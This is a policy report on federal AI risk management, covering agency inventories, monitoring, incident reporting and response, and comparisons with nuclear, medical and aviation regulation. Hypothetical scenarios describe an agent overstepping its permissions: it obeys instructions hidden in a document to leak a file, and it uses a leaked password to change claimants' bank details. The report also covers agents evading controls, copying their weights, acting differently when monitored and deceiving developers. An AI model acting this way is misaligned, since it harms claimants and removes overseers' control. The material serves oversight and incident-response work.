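FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded, based on inquiries to 28 of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Energy decided that two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact after all. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent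 review was unfinished. Waivers were rare. FedScoop described only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which waived the independent review for a use that did not need a waiver because it was not labelled high-impact.

The Department of Transportation was among the agencies that had posted no update by then. The public record of its main inventory, first issued in 2022, lists the last change as 2 September 2026, but the date doesn't show what changed. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party count, attributes 443 of the 445 high-impact uses to twelve other agencies, so the department reported at most two. That is few for a department that runs the nation's air traffic control.

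Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The third-party count includes a breakdown, but about 70% of its entries are blank, partly because agencies need not report on uses that are not yet deployed. Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 uses, reporting an established process for 16 and one in progress for 78, and marking 34 as not applicable. A blank does not prove that the agency skipped the work, and "established" is the agency's own description.

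Official audits have also found problems with classification and records. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification and an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). GAO's wider review of agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 found incomplete entries. These findings concern lists, labels and governance, and do not measure how well the tools work.

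### An agency judging its own system

The agency that wants the tool also decides how risky it is, which is the main weakness of the process. This first step matters most because a use that the agency does not label high-impact avoids all seven practices. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 kept their riskier label while 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

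Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. That test would be harder to evade, since most risky systems inform a person who then decides. It would also cover many minor tools, leaving reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

The Department of Transportation has a milder form of the same conflict. Its chief data and AI officer promotes AI, manages AI investments, approves high-impact uses and conducts the annual audit of the policy. The expert committee provides some protection, but it reports to a board that the officer vice-chairs.

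Supporters of self-assessment can reply that the agency knows the use best. An outside tester could measure how often the runway tool is wrong, but FAA staff know whether managers act on its alerts and what happens at an airport when they do. The agency must also publish its uses of AI, which lets outsiders object. Publication has led to at least one correction. The department's inventory used to list ChatGPT as in use at the FAA's air traffic organisation. When a reporter asked about the entry, the FAA said it was an error and the department removed it, according to FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*.

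Publishing safeguard details is a weaker check when an agency can later remove them. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security lowered the label on a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard details it had published. It also moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes both changes. Outsiders noticed them only because they could compare the new inventory with the old one.

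Even a complete entry gives readers little to check. OMB asks mostly multiple-choice questions about safeguards, such as whether the agency has tested the system, and does not ask for an error rate in any of them. An agency's local knowledge is a good reason for it to run the tests, but does not justify keeping the results private unless the law requires it. Publishing the results, along with a reason for every lowered label, would make the case for relying on local knowledge much stronger.

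### Evaluation at purchase

An outside body can also check a model earlier, when the government buys it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, to evaluate models at purchase. OMB tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance, so one evaluation could save dozens of agencies from repeating the same tests. CAISI would also be evaluating a tool that it does not need for its own work.

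But M-25-21 applies to a particular use of AI, so even if CAISI evaluated a language model, the FAA would still have to test it on the FAA's own runway incident reports. It would have to repeat the test if the vendor replaced the model and the change made the earlier results misleading.

The contract partly determines whether the FAA can do so. OMB recommends terms that provide for monitoring after the purchase and stop vendors from training their commercial products on government data without permission. GSA issued its own long-awaited AI clause around the end of September 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the clause were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

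## Monitoring deployed systems and handling incidents

A system that passes its tests can still become unsafe in use. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to read claims, and the model misreads 2% of them in tests. The office then redesigns its claim form, and the model makes more errors on the new layout. Clerks start using the model to summarise medical letters, which nobody tested. Later the vendor switches to a newer model. After any of these changes, the 2% figure may be wrong.

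Engineers call a change in the inputs, such as the new form, "drift". Say it doubles the misread rate to 4%, and staff recheck 50 random claims a week. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must recheck

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}}{0.04 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 390 \text{ claims}$$

That takes almost eight weeks, during which an office that handles 2,000 claims a week would misread about 300 extra claims. Rechecking 200 a week would cut the delay to two weeks but take four times as much staff time.

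Monitoring can also reveal patterns across thousands of outputs that operation-time assurance would miss by checking them one at a time.

### What practitioners monitor and what they lack

In 2025 CAISI asked practitioners what they monitor after release and what obstacles they face. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers.

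CAISI held three online workshops, one with 33 staff from federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from academia, civil society and industry, and one with 157 people at a meeting of the NIST AI Consortium. These figures total 216, but the publication gives a total of over 250. The team also reviewed 87 papers. At the largest workshop, where people could choose more than one role, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors. The result is a list of problems that informed people raised, perhaps weighted towards researchers' concerns, and not a measure of how common each problem is.

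| What to monitor | Example in the benefits office | Gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Accuracy on a sample of claims | Correct answers for comparison are late, costly or unavailable |
| Operation | Outages and response times | Logs sit in many separate systems |
| Human factors | How often clerks overrule the model | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
| Security | Hidden instructions in uploaded documents | A model may behave differently when monitored |
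| Compliance | Use that breaks the law or the vendor's terms | Many organisations do not track violations, and rules keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Longer waits for some groups of claimants | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single report |

Practitioners also lacked trusted standards across all six kinds of monitoring. They were often unsure what to measure, which tools had been vetted, and how to respond to an anomaly. OMB already requires agencies to monitor high-impact uses, so the benefits office would have to do so without an accepted method.

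The office sees claims and complaints, while the vendor sees changes to the model, so neither may connect a rise in complaints with an update. Sharing logs would help, but they contain medical details. Some tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, summarise large numbers of conversations instead. This protects users' privacy but loses detail, and Clio cannot determine for certain what a user intended.

Workshop participants saw few incentives for companies to report their own incidents, or to build monitoring that customers won't pay for. Human factors also came up more often, relative to other topics, in the workshop than in the papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject. If clerks in the benefits office overrule the model less often, the model may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading its answers carefully. The office would need an independent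 recheck to tell which.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The AI Action Plan had directed NIST to help include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the AI industry supports, distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines them as follows:

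- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that they can learn from one another and prevent harm.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority, usually from a company and within a set time, that a qualifying incident has happened.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

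If the benefits office's model leaked a claimant's file, staff who cut off the model's access would be responding to the incident. Notifying a regulator would be reporting, and a warning from the vendor to other developers would be information sharing.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report incidents does not give anyone the ability to respond to them. It also warns that companies may share less information if sharing can accidentally trigger reporting duties, and that deadlines can be too short for thorough analysis. The companies that support the Forum would benefit from longer deadlines, but early reports can be wrong. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address this problem, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order required both until 2025.

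In her abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University criticises current records of AI incidents for relying on second-hand accounts. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) also suggests linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems. If the federal inventory of AI uses had such links, readers could see which tools had failed. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, pointed out that little can be inferred from isolated incidents about how likely they are to recur. Estimating that likelihood also requires a measure of how much the system is used, just as calculating a crash rate requires mileage.

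In November NIST published a report on the workshop. NIST's planned work includes updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, which it last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### What counts as an incident

In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident to the workshop. In the first, someone attacks an AI system and endangers its security. In the second, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. NIST might limit the second category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

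*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) uses a wider definition from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The definition covers undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes immediate or potential harm to people or property.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a third term, "control incident", for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The term applies whether or not the actions affect anyone outside.

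The definitions give different answers for three invented events at the benefits office, where the model now works as an agent:

| Event | Raunak and Cihon | Brennen | NIST, NSA and CISA (control incident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's document and sends out someone else's file | Yes, as an attack | Yes | No, because an adversary instructed it |
| The agent misreads the new form and wrongly rejects 300 claims | Yes, unless NIST excludes this kind of harm | Yes | No, because it compromises no control |
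| The agent gives itself access to payment records, and staff reverse this before any harm | Probably not, without an attacker or harm | Yes | Yes |

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, adds that AI can be a deceiver, for instance when it helps an attacker write more convincing phishing messages. In that case, the AI is neither under attack nor malfunctioning.

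The definition of an incident affects what the government would learn. In-Q-Tel analysed 169 incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021, and 95% involved no attacker, so a reporting system limited to attacks would have missed them. Media reports probably undercount attacks, since victims may keep quiet, but the share without an attacker is so large that the system clearly needs to cover malfunctions too. But a duty to report all potential harm could include almost every wrong answer from a medical chatbot, which would make the serious cases hard to find.

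### Practices for training and evaluation

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

In the first stage, the developer gives an agent only the access its task requires, limits its network connections to an approved list where possible, blocks ways for it to copy its own weights, and builds a way to stop the agent quickly. Under the guidance, developers should expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, and should therefore treat a forgotten password as a likely escape route.

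The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. It recommends that developers set criteria and severity scores for both and practise their response. The last stage includes notifying the government and informing the public, but all ten practices are voluntary. The guidance leaves severity scores for future work, so two developers could rate the same escape very differently.

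### One incident from detection to return

Suppose a monitor at the benefits office shows that the agent has changed 40 claimants' bank details, which it was only supposed to read. The office could handle the incident in six steps:

1. **Detect.** Staff check the alert against the payment records and find that the agent used a password somebody had left in a shared folder.
2. **Contain.** They cancel the password, withdraw the agent's permissions and hold payments to the 40 accounts.
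3. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone restarts or updates the agent, they save the model version, its settings and instructions, the documents it read and the log of its actions.
4. **Notify.** They tell the claimants and the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem. If the event is also a cybersecurity incident, federal law requires the office to report it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
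5. **Correct.** They restore the bank details, remove the password from the folder and give the agent a read-only account. Retraining the model would not be enough, because the next version could find the same password.
6. **Decide on return to service.** They test the new limits in an isolated copy of the system. An official who does not depend on the agent to meet targets then decides whether it can return, perhaps at first only to draft payments for clerks to approve.

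Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued at the workshop that the usual response cycle still applies to agents but has a weak point in each phase. Containment, for example, has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, because isolating part of a network may not stop it. Before an incident happens, investigators also need to have started recording everything required to reproduce the agent's behaviour. A model can respond differently to the same input, so running it again may not reproduce the fault.

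The second and third steps can conflict. If staff let the agent continue under observation, they may learn how it bypasses controls, but it may also do more damage. Brennen recommends that a response policy include guidance on when to watch and when to intervene.

### Shutting down or keeping the service

It can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed. Brennen therefore recommends that, before deployment, every system have a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do with the system in the meantime.

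Suppose the cause takes four weeks to find. The office decides 2,000 claims a week with the agent and can decide 500 with clerks alone. If the agent keeps running, it sends 1% of payments to the wrong account. If clerks approve each of its drafts, they catch 90% of those errors, but the office decides only 1,200 claims a week.

| Choice | Late claims after four weeks | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
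| Keep the agent running | 0 | 80 |
| Shut it down | 6,000 | 0 |
| Let it draft, with clerks approving | 3,200 | About 5 |

If clerks' own mistakes are ignored, shutting the agent down does less harm than leaving it running only if a wrong payment is more than 75 times as bad as a late claim. Many claimants would lose little from a short delay, but some would be unable to pay their rent. The calculation also assumes that the agent does nothing worse than before. An agent that has just bypassed one control may bypass another, which is a strong reason to withdraw its permissions even if it continues to draft.

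Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services described similar choices for cases where other systems depend on the AI. Staff may have to stop an agent mid-task, return to an earlier version of the model, or isolate the documents the AI consults. An earlier version can work well after a bad update, but it would not help if the new claim form had caused the problem. Shutting down the AI is much less harmful if staff can still do the work without it, which the Department of Transportation requires for its own high-impact uses.

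### How aviation learns from accidents and near-misses

Aviation has separate arrangements for reporting accidents, collecting near-misses and investigating causes.

Under 49 CFR Part 830, an aircraft operator must immediately notify the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records, and file a written report within ten days of an accident.

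Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report lesser problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so the reports do not go straight to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or licence suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation on record in the past five years.

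After an investigation, the NTSB can recommend changes but not impose them. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which separates finding causes from assigning blame.

Other fields have tried to copy this model. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 workshop on an NTSB-style investigator for cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but the board could not compel evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025.

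### What exists for AI

The federal government has parts of this system for AI in particular sectors, but no general version.

| Arrangement | For AI at federal level |
|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Only in some sectors, such as NHTSA's crash reports and reports on medical devices |
| Confidential near-miss reports with protection from penalties | No general system, though aviation's covers AI in aircraft |
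| Independent investigator | The NTSB for transport accidents, with no equivalent for general-purpose AI |

CISA has sent OMB a broader final rule that will require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments (Chemical Facility Security News, *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). OMB announced that it had received the rule on 2 October 2026, almost a year after Congress's deadline for publishing it. A power company might have to report a cyberattack on its AI system under such a rule, but not a failure unrelated to a cyberattack.

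Aviation's near-miss reporting system would be harder to copy for frontier models. Pilots have a reason to report because doing so can protect them from FAA penalties. AI developers face few federal safety rules, so similar protection would be worth less to them, though protection from lawsuits might be valuable. With so few frontier developers, readers might also identify one even from an anonymous report. The system could instead invite reports from individual engineers, as aviation does with pilots, and protect them from employer retaliation.

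Two state laws partly fill the gap in mandatory reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

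California's definition mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. But it also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. This clause covers some near-misses because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The law exempts the reports from public records requests but, unlike the FAA, doesn't protect those who report from penalties.

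The California law applies only to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so it can miss a highly capable model that took less computing power to train. Neither state has created an independent investigator like the NTSB. The benefits office also would not have to report its 300 wrongly rejected claims under either law, because both laws place their duties on model developers.

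## Comparison with nuclear reactors and medical devices

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale. Both agencies can withhold approval until the maker supplies the required evidence, so they are obvious models for anyone who wants stricter federal control of AI.

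### How safe a reactor should be

The NRC set its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, that limit is 5 in 10 million a year. A similar limit applies to deaths from cancer.

These health objectives are hard to calculate because they depend on the wind and on how fast people evacuate. NRC staff therefore use simpler benchmarks. NRC (1997) gives the best known, which is at most one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Another limits large releases of radioactive material that happen before neighbours can leave.

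Per hour, the core-damage benchmark works out at

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{8{,}760} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

The benchmark for reactor core damage is 11 times looser than the FAA's guide figure for a single catastrophic failure condition, but about nine times stricter than the total for a whole aircraft. The FAA's figure allows for up to 100 such conditions per aircraft, or $10^{-7}$ an hour in total. Core damage also does not necessarily kill anyone. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island destroyed much of a reactor's core and caused no immediate deaths.

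To get a licence, an applicant must meet detailed rules on matters such as cooling and containment, and the NRC must find that the plant adequately protects the public. Meeting the benchmark is not a licensing requirement, and the NRC says staff should use the safety goals "in a more generic sense and not to make specific licensing decisions". An independent advisory committee recommended making the core-damage figure a fundamental goal, but the Commission rejected this in 2000.

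### A small fault tree

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from one safeguard's failure to the component failures that could cause it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then supply power, and each fails 2% of the time. Engineers add a probability of 0.001 for causes that disable both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood. The fault tree for emergency power gives

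$$P = 0.02 \times 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.0014$$

If both generators fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core, but it fails 5% of the time.

| Generators | Steam pump | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Core safe | About 0.05 |
| Both fail | Works | Core safe | 0.0000665 |
| Both fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.0000035 |

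This sequence uses 3.5% of the benchmark. Analysts add up many such sequences to get the figure for the plant.

The 2% comes from records of the regular tests that plants run on their generators. If 60 of 3,000 starts failed across the industry in one year, engineers can expect about the same rate the next. The 0.001 contributes most of the total but is much less certain, because failures from a shared cause are rare. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all the emergency generators. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. Only one of the five was American, so this record does not show that US plants miss the benchmark, but it is a reason to treat calculated frequencies as estimates rather than measurements.

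### Why a neural network has no rate to enter

Now suppose that a neural network reads the plant's sensors and starts the steam pump when both generators have failed. If the network fails to do so with probability $q$, the frequency of core damage from this sequence becomes

$$0.00007 \times (0.05 + 0.95\,q)$$

Testing the network on a year of ordinary sensor data would not measure $q$, the probability of failure when the plant has lost power. Some sensors may then have stopped working, and the rest may give readings that were not in the training data. As with the pedestrian detector at dusk, an error rate measured on one mixture of inputs does not apply to another, so engineers cannot use the same rate in different fault trees. If every plant uses the same network, a single flaw can also affect them all.

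Engineers can also work backwards from an allowed frequency to a limit on $q$. If they allow this sequence a frequency of 5 in a million reactor-years, $q$ can be at most about 0.023. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 133 trials without a failure. A fleet of 100 such reactors would need about 19,000 years to produce that many real emergencies, so the trials must take place in a simulator, and the result depends on how realistic the simulated sensor readings are. If the engineers instead assume that the network always fails, this sequence alone uses 70% of the benchmark.

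The National Academies study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same difficulty for learned components in general. It contrasts an image classifier's 97% accuracy with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers commonly demand, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

The two figures are not directly comparable. The 97% is per image and comes from a 2019 model that was marked correct if the right label was among its five best guesses. The one in a billion, at least in aviation, is per flight hour and counts only catastrophes. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Even if each safeguard failed only 3% of the time, a designer would need six that fail independently to get below one in a billion.

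The committee therefore wants engineers to design whole systems that stay safe when the learned component is wrong, for instance by adding radar to a camera. It also wants components that can output an uncertainty estimate for each input, so that another safeguard can take over when needed. Because the training examples serve as the component's specification, engineers should specify how much data it needs and how that data must vary. For the pump network, they would state how many simulated blackouts to include and which sensors should have failed in each.

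### What the NRC has decided about AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no rule specifically on AI. It says it does not regulate AI as a standalone technology, but evaluates AI tools when they are part of an activity it already regulates. In October 2024 it published a review that found its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides generally sufficient.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that the review still found possible gaps in 71 guides. For example, some guides assume that a person will take an action by hand, and some test programmes might leave out AI. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred various kinds of guidance and ranked new rulemaking, relying on industry AI standards and changing nothing among the least desirable options. Dennis also noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both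 find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. In November 2026 the NRC still described work on particular applications as a future task.

The NRC and two national laboratories have carried out a trial review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock application for a tool that monitors the purification of liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactors. A physics model predicts what each sensor should read, and the tool uses differences between the predictions and the actual readings to estimate which component or sensor is faulty.

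The reviewers first rated the application's readiness on performance, robustness, transparency, security and usability. They then asked for missing information, such as how the developers split their data between training and testing, what happens when a faulty sensor is removed, and how operators would know when to recalibrate the tool. Vilim and colleagues concluded that the accuracy required of an AI tool should depend on how its errors affect the safety of the system, as in the calculation of $q$ above, but left that for future work.

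This was a fairly easy case because the tool relies on known physics and diagnoses faults instead of controlling a reactor. The laboratories presented a draft of their full report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that an international project found that being able to explain an AI system's output is not enough for uses with more serious consequences.

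In March 2026 the NRC unveiled a new licensing framework for any type of reactor, which lets designers use risk analyses to set safety requirements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). By July it had also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The lack of reliable failure rates for machine-learned components matters more when a licence depends heavily on risk analysis.

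### How medical devices reach the market

The FDA's basic standard is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Valid scientific evidence must show that a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, and that the device gives a significant share of intended patients a worthwhile result. The FDA sets no general numerical limit on harm. It may accept a heart implant that sometimes kills if patients would otherwise die, but it would not accept a cosmetic device with the same risk.

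| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to one already on sale | Substantial equivalence to the existing device |
| De Novo classification | New type, low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance, given suitable controls |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance, with clinical evidence |

By July 2025, 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's public list had come through 510(k) clearance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. This route is quicker because the manufacturer compares the device with an older one and often needs no new trial on patients. But small losses in accuracy can add up when each device is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a program finds 92% of strokes on brain scans, and reviewers accept each successor if it is at most two percentage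 points worse than the last. After five generations, the program on sale could find only 82%.

The FDA's list of AI medical devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 in the year to its September 2026 update, and none of the devices used generative AI (The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026)). About 76% are for radiology (IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026)). Most of the devices therefore do something narrow, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan.

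Doctors and patients may use generative AI that the FDA has not reviewed as a medical device. The FDA's powers depend on what a manufacturer intends its product for, so a general chatbot can answer medical questions without counting as a device. Congress has also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for the advice.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the paper suggests assessing a device's competence with benchmarks, confirming the results in clinical use, and matching later monitoring to the risk. The FDA's paper received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

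### Approving updates in advance

The FDA's system assumes that a device will stay largely the same after review, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. That suits an artificial hip better than software that its maker retrains twice a year. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress changed the law in 2022 to allow a predetermined change control plan. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it will make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

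A plan for the stroke program might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The company could release a new version only if tests showed, with 95% confidence, that it found at least 90% of strokes. If a version finds 282 of 300 strokes (94%), the 95% confidence interval starts at about 91% and the version passes. If it finds 94 of 100, the rate is the same, but the interval starts at about 89% and the version fails. The plan therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the required detection rate.

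It should also limit the number of attempts. A version that really finds only 90% of strokes has about a 5% chance of passing the test with 300 strokes. If the company tried ten such versions on ten new sets of scans, the chance that at least one would pass would be nearly 40%.

A plan works only for changes the manufacturer can foresee. The company could not use this plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

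### Clinical evidence and recalls

Two studies have examined whether AI devices with little clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. After adjustment for type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

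Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of the 182 recall events happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. But one device could have several events, and the study's survival figures imply that only about 32 devices were recalled in their first year. A few devices with repeated recalls therefore contributed much of the early total.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 43 of which had recalls. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall hazard of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so the second is not an independent test of the first.

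The link is plausible but uncertain, because both studies were observational and companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the first study but had 92% of the recall events, perhaps partly because widely sold products attract more reports.

A low recall rate is also weak evidence of safety. If a program misses a stroke and the doctor misses it too, the error may go unreported. In a 2024 report, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify any new legal powers it needs for AI devices. Congress has since told the FDA to assess whether it needs more power to monitor these devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

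### Six regimes side by side

| System | Who must prove what | Numerical target | Independent review | Power to stop use | Reporting duty | Control of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Applicant shows adequate protection of the public | One core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, as a benchmark | NRC staff and an advisory committee | NRC can refuse a licence or order a shutdown | Serious events, within hours | NRC approval if a change raises risk more than minimally |
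| Medical devices | Manufacturer shows reasonable assurance, or equivalence to an existing device | None in general | FDA, for most AI devices | FDA can refuse a device or order a recall | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | New submission, unless an authorised plan covers the change |
| Aircraft | Applicant shows that the design meets airworthiness rules | One in a billion flight hours per catastrophic condition, in guidance | FAA, which delegates some checks to company staff | FAA can suspend a certificate or ground a fleet | Accidents and serious incidents | FAA approval of design changes |
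| Road vehicles | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicles to equipment standards | None for driving software | Usually none before use | NHTSA can order a recall | Qualifying crashes with automation on | Company decides |
| Military systems | Programme shows that the remaining risk is acceptable | Guide figures for probability | Test office for major programmes; senior review of some weapons | Department can refuse or withdraw a system | Internal mishap reports | New tests, and a new review after a substantial change to some weapons |
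| Frontier models | No general federal duty to prove safety | None published | CAISI, if the developer agrees | No general licensing power | No general federal duty; some state laws | Developer decides |

Numerical targets exist for reactors and large aircraft, where one accident can be catastrophic and engineers have decades of records on similar parts. Both industries also have few designs, so an agency can spend years reviewing each one. A fixed limit makes less sense in medicine, where the acceptable risk depends on how ill the patient is.

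Whether people can decline a technology's risks explains some of the differences in federal review. People living near a reactor cannot decline its risks the way a patient can decline a medical device, which is a good reason to review the reactor before it operates. However, pedestrians cannot decline the risks of robotaxis either, and most robotaxis need no federal review before use.

That gap dates from 1966, when Congress wrote the vehicle safety law. At the time, the federal government regulated cars and the states licensed drivers. Driving software does a driver's work but comes as part of a car, so neither system was designed to test it. Frontier models have only a handful of leading developers, which would make licensing practical in that respect, but no law makes any agency responsible for it.

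### What AI regulators could copy

Incident reporting is the easiest part to copy because it does not require a theory of how neural networks fail. The National Academies recommend learning from incidents and near-misses by having an independent body analyse their causes and by requiring upgrades to systems already in use.

Change control would suit driving software. A plan like the FDA's could require a robotaxi company to test its software on a fixed set of scenarios before each release, including encounters with stopped school buses, and to report the results to NHTSA. Frontier AI developers would find such a plan harder to write because they often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. They could instead commit in advance to particular tests and to how they will respond to each score.

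Independent review is useful even without a pass mark. In the mock nuclear review, reviewers found important questions left unanswered in the application, even though nobody had yet set the required accuracy. A similar review for AI would require legal access to the developer's data and enough expert staff to use it.

Other features of these regimes depend on the product. A reactor can run for decades with much the same design, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to respond. A review of that length could last for much of the time that a frontier model is its developer's latest version.

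The FDA also reviews a device for a stated use. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so a similar approval would have to cover one application at a time, such as a chatbot for patients recovering from surgery. Even then, the developer of the underlying model might update the model without the chatbot maker's knowledge.

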